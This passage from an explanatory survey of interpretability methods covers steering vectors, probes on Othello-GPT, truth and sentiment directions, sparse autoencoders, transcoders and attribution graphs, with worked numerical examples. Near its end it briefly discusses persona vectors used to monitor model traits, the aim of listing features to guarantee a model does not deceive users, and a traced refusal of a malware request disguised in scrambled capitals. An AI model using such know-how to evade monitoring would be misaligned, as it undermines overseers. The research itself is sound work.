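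The same work found very different results for function vectors, which researchers extract from worked examples of a task and add to the stream to make the model perform it. Adding such a vector had almost no effect when it was rescaled to the size of the change that correct examples naturally cause. The successful interventions moved the stream tens of times further than that. They changed the output without restoring the state that the model reaches by itself, though the test covered only one task and one layer per model.

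### A board inside a game-playing model

The clearest case of finding a concept and confirming that the model uses it comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip trapped ones. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games written as lists of moves. It never saw a board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. It did almost as well after training on games that left out one of the four opening moves, so it had not simply memorised games.

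Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4 percent, compared with 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did so nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Their linear probes on the same model then reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent on the original labels.

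The first section's example explains the difference. Let $a$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if not, and let $b$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, so its colour can't be read from any single direction. A linear probe can still identify the empty squares, about 53 percent of the total. If it guesses the colour of the rest, it gets about 76 percent right, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

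They then tested whether the model uses these directions. In each of 1,000 positions, they picked a disc and added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves the predictions included and the legal moves they left out.

| Change to the board | Errors without editing the stream | Nonlinear editing | Adding a direction |
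|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' nonlinear edits take several steps of gradient descent through the probe. A single vector addition worked at least as well.

The weights partly confirm this. The vectors that first-layer attention heads write for a played move had an average cosine similarity of −0.86 with the probes' "empty" directions, so the heads seem to mark a square as occupied by writing a vector roughly opposite to "empty". The probes' accuracy at distinguishing empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8 percent before these heads to 98.9 percent after them.

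The model can also find legal moves without the complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits run in parallel.

In smaller models, a probe can read the board from the activations even if the model does not use that representation to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained Othello models of different depths, and probes read the board from the first layer about equally well in all of them. Editing this representation changed the moves to fit the edited board in a four-layer model with one head per layer, but not in the one-layer model.

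*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. Othello remains an easy case because every square has a known state and the model has little else to represent.

### Truth

Concepts in ordinary language rarely have such clean labels. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to look for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models. They first swapped whole residual stream vectors between this statement and one about Toronto. Swapping the vectors at the end of the statement changed whether the model labeled it true, so they looked for the direction there.

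In the main test, they gave the model a statement that translated a Spanish word correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether the statement was true. They added each method's vector at the end of a false statement, scaled to move the output of the method's own probe from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. A score of 0 means the vector had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

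| Training statements | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

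The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict how well they steered. The difference of means steered much better in the smaller model, as the two-dimensional example suggests. Part of the gap may be due to vector length, because a probe's vector scaled in this way can never be longer than the difference of means. The advantage was smaller in the larger model, and it reversed in some of the tests that tried to make the model treat true statements as false.

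The last two rows are a control. Marks and Tegmark trained these probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely. The probes classified truth poorly, but their difference-of-means direction steered the model well. This may be because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements in the 70B model. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show which of two correlated concepts a direction represents.

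Truth and likelihood often differ in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the statement false. Across the negated city statements, truth and likelihood have a correlation of −0.63. The probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on datasets like this. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not", perhaps because those probes had also learned something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

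Training on both plain and negated statements helped, mostly on other negated statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false for "x is larger than y" was roughly opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", but in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds of statement shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial facts, so they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

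In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest how such a direction could arise. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict the rest. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. The model first memorised individual facts and much later separated true statements from false ones along a direction, which lowered its loss.

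### Sentiment

All three methods can be compared on one concept, sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used sentences such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and also tested two methods that need no labels. One splits the vectors into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other, and the second takes the direction of greatest variance.

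In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, logistic regression and the difference of means gave almost the same direction (cosine 0.99). The lowest cosine between any two of the five directions was 0.73. Tigges and colleagues then swapped values along each direction between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4B and counted how often the model's prediction flipped.

| Method | Template sentences | Real film reviews |
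|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Greatest variance | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because it is trained to produce this effect. But memorising the training sentences can't explain its lead, because the table's sentences used new adjectives and the film reviews came from a different dataset. When the search used two or three dimensions instead of one, it flipped fewer film reviews (49.0 and 39.4 percent), probably because the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the template.

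Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews. A model that was always right would drop from 100 to 62 percent. Ablating the direction only at commas removed 36 percent, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model seems to store a summary of the preceding words at commas and use it at later tokens.

A single direction may not capture everything about a concept. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this by comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same event while varying how the sentiment is used.

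### From single concepts to a thousand

In 2025 Chen and others automated the contrast method for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting directions, called persona vectors. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference of their means. Developers can read the stream along this direction to monitor the trait, or subtract a multiple of the direction to suppress it, for example after further training has accidentally shifted the model's character. Later work made ten such vectors, one for each end of each of the five standard personality dimensions, and combined them by addition.

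*From Stories to Features* (2026) tested steering on a much larger scale, with 1,035 pairs of opposing features in three families of models. A language model wrote prompts about each pair's theme that favoured neither side, and the experimenters kept 24 per pair. While the tested model answered, they added a vector to the stream at every new token. The vector's length was 10, 25 or 50 percent of the stream's average length at that layer.

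A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the feature, how relevant it was to the prompt, and how fluent it was. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary mean of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0, so a vector that fills the text with the concept but ruins the grammar scores 0. Steering worked in all three families by this measure.

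The experiment is strong evidence that models respond to directions for a wide range of concepts. It is weaker evidence that models normally use those directions, because a vector half as long as the residual stream vector may be far larger than any the model produces for that feature on its own. An average score also doesn't show the individual answers that moved the wrong way.

### Steering that reverses on some inputs

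Braun measured how often these reversals occur. For each of the 36 behaviours, he added the steering vector on 500 new questions and recorded the change in the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The difference rose on average, but it fell on about a third of the questions. That proportion ranged from 3 to 50 percent, depending on the behaviour. A positive average can hide these reversals. For example, if steering adds 2 to the difference on two thirds of the questions and subtracts 1 on the rest, the average change is still 1.

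Steering had larger average effects and fewer reversals for behaviours that scored high on two geometric measurements. The first is how well the individual differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ align with their average, measured by the cosine. If three questions give differences of (3, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is (1, 0), which points the opposite way from the third. The second is the ratio from the two-dimensional example above, the gap between the class means divided by the spread within a class, measured along the steering direction.

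Braun also projected the activations onto directions from trained classifiers, and these directions separated the classes even for behaviours where steering works poorly. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 vectors he used to fit the classifiers. Those vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and with fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

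Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The vectors they gave for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind steered clearly better than the others. Agreement between the individual differences helps predict which behaviours are steerable, but prompts with instructions or examples increased that agreement without improving the steering.

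Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours. The evidence is consistent with this, but it is correlational and comes from one model. Tan and others, whose experiments Braun built on, found that part of the unreliability came from models' bias towards certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". They also found that much the same behaviours were hard to steer in Llama 2 and Qwen, which suggests the cause is not specific to one training run.

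*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a related predictor, based on how easily a linear readout aligned with the output can recover the concept. Across 24 concept families, higher values correlated with stronger steering by difference of means. Some concepts were present in the stream in a nonlinear form, and adding the difference of means had no steering effect for them.

### Swaps that use dormant pathways

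*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap along a direction can also succeed for the wrong reason, although swapping seems safer than steering because it uses only values that occur on real texts.

Suppose a component has two activations. The first is 1 on text A and −1 on text B, but nothing downstream reads it. The second is 0 on both texts, but would change the output if it were ever active. Neither carries the feature to the output. Now swap along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking the value from A and putting it into B:

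$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second activation is now 1, which changes the output and makes $v$ appear to encode the feature. Replacing both activations with those from A would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. The swap changed the output because it turned a difference in a disconnected direction into activation along a dormant one.

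This can easily happen inside an MLP layer. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons that write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the John and Mary task and found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task.

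Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including inventors of the method, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion", because they argue that the swap reveals a real fact about how the network responds. They also object that swaps in the MLP layers gave the expected name at most 4.2 percent of the time, though GPT-2 solves 91.6 percent of the original sentences. In their own study of a larger model, Alpaca, swaps succeeded about 85 percent of the time. They therefore see the MLP result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the logits moved, and logits can move a lot without changing the top prediction.

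Another of Wu and colleagues' arguments is less convincing. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its disconnected part and checking whether the swap still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network whose three hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output weights are (0, 2, 1), so that it copies its input. Replacing the third activation in a run on input 1 with its value from a run on input 5 gives an output of 5. After removing the disconnected part of that direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), they get only 1.8. So the direction seems to fail the test, even though both sides consider it genuine.

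However, the 1.8 comes from using the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The diagonal direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory then passes as well, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

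The low accuracy weakens the MLP example, but a successful swap can still create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but explaining how the model computes its answer requires further evidence, such as the effect of replacing the whole component.

Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. They found a direction there that encodes the position of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the circuit. In the study of inhibition heads described earlier, Merullo and colleagues also found a position signal in this task, but they started from the weights rather than searching for a successful swap.

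## How are directions found without choosing the concepts first?

Probes and contrasting texts can only find concepts that a researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without labels, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of only a few of those directions.

### Rebuilding a vector from a dictionary

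For a stream vector $x$, an SAE computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b.$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The vector $f$ has one entry per feature, and there are often 16 to 64 times as many features as stream dimensions. Researchers take each column of $W_d$ as the direction of one feature and the matching entry of $f$ as that feature's value. The rows of $W_e$ are separate reading vectors, which can differ from the columns of $W_d$ to reduce interference. The vector $b$ is a learned baseline, and $c$ contains a learned offset for each feature.

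In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, training minimizes

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Without it, the SAE could rebuild every vector perfectly and learn nothing, by using two features per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. Such a dictionary would have about as many active features on every token as the stream has dimensions.

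The French contract from the earlier example has "French" at 5 and "legal" at 2. Let $b = (1, 0, 1)$ and $x = (4, 4, 3)$, so that $x - b = (3, 4, 2)$. The dictionary has four columns for a three-dimensional stream. For simplicity, the encoder uses these columns as its directions, and every offset in $c$ is −1.

| Feature | Direction | Reading of x − b | Value after offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
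| French | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| Legal | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Recipe | (0.64, −0.6, 0.48) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Poetry | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.2 | 0 |

The offset removes the false reading for "recipe", which leaves two active features. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x = 4\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1\,(0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 1) = (3.4,\ 3.2,\ 2).$$

It misses $x$ by (0.6, 0.8, 1), a squared error of 2, because both values are too low. Even so, with $\lambda = 2$ its loss is 2 + 2 × 5 = 12, whereas the correct values, 5 and 2, would give no error but a loss of 14 because their penalty is larger. Researchers call this downward pull on the values shrinkage. If a feature is orthogonal to the other active ones, the penalty lowers its best value by $\lambda/2$.

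The TopK variant drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest readings unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$ and no offsets, it would keep 5 and 2 in the example and rebuild $x$ exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives 32 to 150 as common values of $k$. A fixed $k$ makes simple and complicated tokens use the same number of features, so BatchTopK shares the total among all the tokens in a batch. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any reading above it unchanged.

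### Naming the columns

Training produces directions without labels. Dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features (*DECODE*, 2026), too many for people to inspect, so language models write most of the labels.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical procedure to describe and score features. A language model was given up to 15 texts on which a feature was most active and wrote a short description. A second copy of the model received the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

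A label can score well even if it is too broad. If a feature responds only to Arabic, the label "text in a foreign script" would also score well, since few of the 50 random texts would be in Russian or Korean. Using only random texts for the test would be worse, because for a feature active on one token in 10,000, a sample of 100 random tokens has a 99 percent chance of containing no positive case.

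Averaging the scores over features also hides problems with the most dominant features, because it gives them the same weight as features that are almost never active. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total activation on a token, in hundreds of SAEs. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active made up a median of 7.8 percent of the total, and over 30 percent in some SAEs. The most dominant features were harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of others.

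### From one MLP layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. They applied the SAE to the activations of its 512 MLP neurons rather than to the residual stream, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

"Towards Monosemanticity" examines a few features closely, including one for Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but these made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which its value was above 5. No single neuron picked out Arabic script in the same way. The neuron whose activations correlated most with the feature responded to a mixture of languages.

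Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. This is good evidence because the SAE is trained without any information about the model's output. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature whose activations had a 0.91 correlation with those of the first feature. However, Bricken and colleagues picked these examples because they were easy to test. They also remained agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

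Cunningham and others applied SAEs to the residual stream of Pythia models at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that automatic labelling worked better on the SAE features than on those from comparable methods.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images too, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. The best-known one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with it, Templeton and colleagues held the feature at a chosen value $v$ while the model ran, which amounts to replacing the stream vector with

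$$x + (v - f_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's column of $W_d$. A version of the model altered in this way became known as Golden Gate Claude. Such steering doesn't show that the other millions of columns are equally meaningful, or that the model has exactly one feature for the bridge.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes which features are present at one place in the network but not how the model computes them. The MLP layer between two places applies a nonlinear function that mixes the contributions of all earlier features. A transcoder deals with this by imitating the layer. It computes a few active features from the layer's input and uses them to predict the layer's output. Its features therefore read from and write to the stream as neurons do, and researchers can compute virtual weights between them.

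In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the features replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the easiest cases did not inflate the result.

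### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph to explain a single prediction on a prompt. The graph has a node for each active feature at each token position, each token's embedding, and each likely next token. An error node at every layer and position holds the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. With these errors added back, the substitute model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and logits on that prompt.

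An edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. The virtual weight adds up all the linear routes from one to the other, both directly along the stream and through attention heads' OV circuits. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns and the normalization factors fixed at the values they had on the prompt. A feature's reading is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

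In the earlier example of virtual weights, a component with an activation of 5 wrote along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a later one read along (0, 1, 0), so the edge between them would be 5 × 0.8 = 4. If a token's embedding adds 1 and an error node adds 1, the later feature's reading is 6, and the sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that most influence the output, which usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

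For "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph shows two kinds of path in parallel. Some features estimate the size of the sum, while others combine the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their usual values. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the estimate of the size. The same intervention on the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The graph was more reliable at predicting which path would break than at predicting the exact answer.

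### What the graph leaves out

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. A 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7 percent, with 235 features active on an average token.

These errors accumulate along a path. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score traces the output's influences all the way back and gives the share that ends at input tokens rather than at errors. Two graphs of the same prompt show the difference:

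| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, a path of two steps retains 0.8², or 64 percent, and a path of four steps retains 41 percent. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths, which probably explains most of the gap between the two replacement scores. In the better graph, 39 percent of the influence still begins at an error node. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training these transcoders, reached a higher replacement score of about 0.8 and a higher completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the scores also depend on the prompts.

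Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graphs don't explain why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" made this prediction more likely, but not that an induction head attended to it because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

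A transcoder could also match the MLP outputs while computing them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features and comparing the effects in the substitute model and the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they agreed much less after many layers. Influence in the graph did predict which features would change when they removed an earlier one, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a prompt, but each hypothesis needs its own test.

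### Splitting and absorption

Features often split as the dictionary grows. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that divides into "investment bank" and "river bank". If the learned directions were the model's own features, a larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add new ones, rather than split them. Splitting can be an improvement, but it is unclear which dictionary has the right level of detail.

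Ameisen and colleagues found a case where splitting had gone too far. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature active on all of them, only features each active on some. *DECODE* describes a worse kind of splitting, in which two features divide the vocabulary of mathematics between them with no discernible rule. Each feature gets a sensible label on its own, so scoring features one at a time misses the problem.

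Absorption makes a general feature miss some cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. The loss can directly reward this. Suppose the model writes "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "the word short" along (0, 1), so the token "short" gives (1, 1).

| Columns of the dictionary | Active on "short" | Error | Sum of values |
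|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Both, with value 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | Only the second, with value 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The first dictionary contains the model's directions, but the second has the same error and a lower penalty. The second can also rebuild every other word that starts with S, because those words lie along (1, 0). TopK doesn't remove the incentive to learn the second dictionary, which leaves room for one more feature. So even an SAE that finds the best possible solution can learn the wrong features, and anyone who uses its "starts with S" feature as a detector will miss some words.

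### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to appear in both, while rare ones vary. Consistent with this, Bricken and colleagues found matching Arabic features in two separately trained transformers.

Different training runs may produce different dictionaries because the model has far more features than the dictionary has columns, so each run picks up a different selection of the rare ones. Each dictionary would then be correct but incomplete. Alternatively, many different sets of directions may reconstruct the activations about equally well, and training arrives at one of them by chance. Synthetic data can help distinguish these explanations, because the experimenter knows the true features and can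 give the dictionary enough columns for all of them.

Korznikov and colleagues built data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 columns and the right level of sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if some column had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent from the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them the most frequent features. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance in this case.

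The test shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee the right directions, but it may exaggerate the problem for language models. By the earlier estimate, 20 active features in 100 dimensions cause a typical interference of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, compared with about 0.26 for an SAE with 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. But the synthetic features were independent, and correlated features would make the task harder.

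### Interpretable features from random directions

In 2025 Heap and others reported that SAEs can produce interpretable features even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. An untrained model still gives every token its own embedding, and the embedding remains in the stream. An SAE can therefore find a direction for the token "Paris", and that direction can be labeled accurately. Interpretable features may partly reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

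Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random sparse autoencoders on a trained model, Gemma-2-2B. In one version they fixed the decoder's columns at random directions and trained the rest, and in another they fixed the encoder's reading vectors at random instead.

| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
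| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU and the others are for BatchTopK. In the second row, guessing gives 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so this test is weak evidence of whether the SAE has learned the model's features. The fully trained SAE does better on the other two tests.

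Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs on all the standard tests. They rely mainly on a third version, in which each column could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8. This version explained 79 percent of the variance, scored 0.88 on labels against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and did at least as well at editing facts. But it is not very random. A column with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a random column would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with that direction. The result shows a serious weakness in the tests, which hardly penalize columns that are well off target, but it doesn't show that any set of columns would score as well.

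In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found related faults in SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of its measures remove selected features and record the damage to linear probes. In some settings, these scores got worse the longer an SAE trained. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Many reported improvements in SAE design may therefore be noise. The most reliable test of quality used sparse probes on 113 datasets.

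### Finding concepts and using them

Two negative results for SAEs on practical tasks appeared in 2025. They came from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and others for steering models and detecting concepts, and from a report by Smith and others at Google DeepMind. Korznikov and colleagues cite both as evidence that SAEs underperform in applications. Chanin also says recent work casts doubt on how well SAEs compare with supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples.

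Supervised methods have an advantage when the concept is known, because they only have to estimate one direction. An SAE has to divide its columns among everything in the data, and its column for the concept may have split into several or may miss some cases because of absorption. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend linear probes or distributed alignment search for known concepts, and SAEs for discovering which features exist. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes the same recommendation in its title.

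This only partly answers the negative results. It explains why a probe should outperform an SAE on a concept that someone has already chosen, but it doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovering unexpected concepts. To show that, researchers would have to compare SAEs with other discovery methods, such as clustering the activations or having a language model read the texts.

An SAE can still help researchers discover features even if its dictionary is incorrect. If a feature responds to something unexpected, a researcher can collect new texts with and without it, compute the difference between their mean activations, and test that direction by ablation. The finding then no longer depends on the SAE. Arbitrary splits and absorbed words make the first step less accurate, but the later tests can reveal that a feature is meaningless.

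Other uses do depend on the dictionary being right. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes an ambition called enumerative safety, which is to list all of a model's features to guarantee that it will not, for instance, deceive its users. The guarantee would fail if the list left out rare features, which SAEs recover worst. It would also have to hold on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

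## Does a feature keep its direction from layer to layer?

An SAE, a probe or a difference of means gives a feature's direction at one layer. If layer 5 writes a vector to the residual stream, that vector is still a term in the sum at layer 40. But later layers can write along the same direction, so both the total along it and its meaning can change.

Suppose an early layer marks a text as French by writing 5 times the direction (1, 0, 0).

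| What later layers add | Stream afterwards | Reading along (1, 0, 0) | Does the stream still represent "French"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | Yes |
| (5, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | 10 | Yes, more strongly |
| (−5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | No |
| (−5, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 0 | Yes, along (0, 1, 0) |
| (−5, 0, 0), then (5, 0, 0) to mark a question | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | No, the direction now marks a question |

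Someone who reads only the old direction would mistake the fourth row for erasure and miss the change of meaning in the last row. Whether a vector persists depends only on the sum, but whether it keeps its meaning depends on what later components write along its direction and how they use that direction.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The oldest way to compare layers uses the unembedding matrix, which has one direction per token. In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied this matrix to the stream in the middle of the network, a method known as the logit lens:

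$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_l)\big)$$

The final stream is $x_L = x_l + \sum_{k\ge l} f_k(x_k)$, so the logit lens leaves out everything later layers add and shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $l$. The lens works for a concept only if the concept already lies along the unembedding direction of a related token.

Features often keep their directions through the late layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On a prompt about the planet Mars, whose answer is "red", the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. Below layer 58 it showed only fragments such as "vah". Those fragments could mean that the information isn't there yet, or that it lies along other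 directions.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and others introduced in 2023, allows for other directions by learning a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)\big)$$

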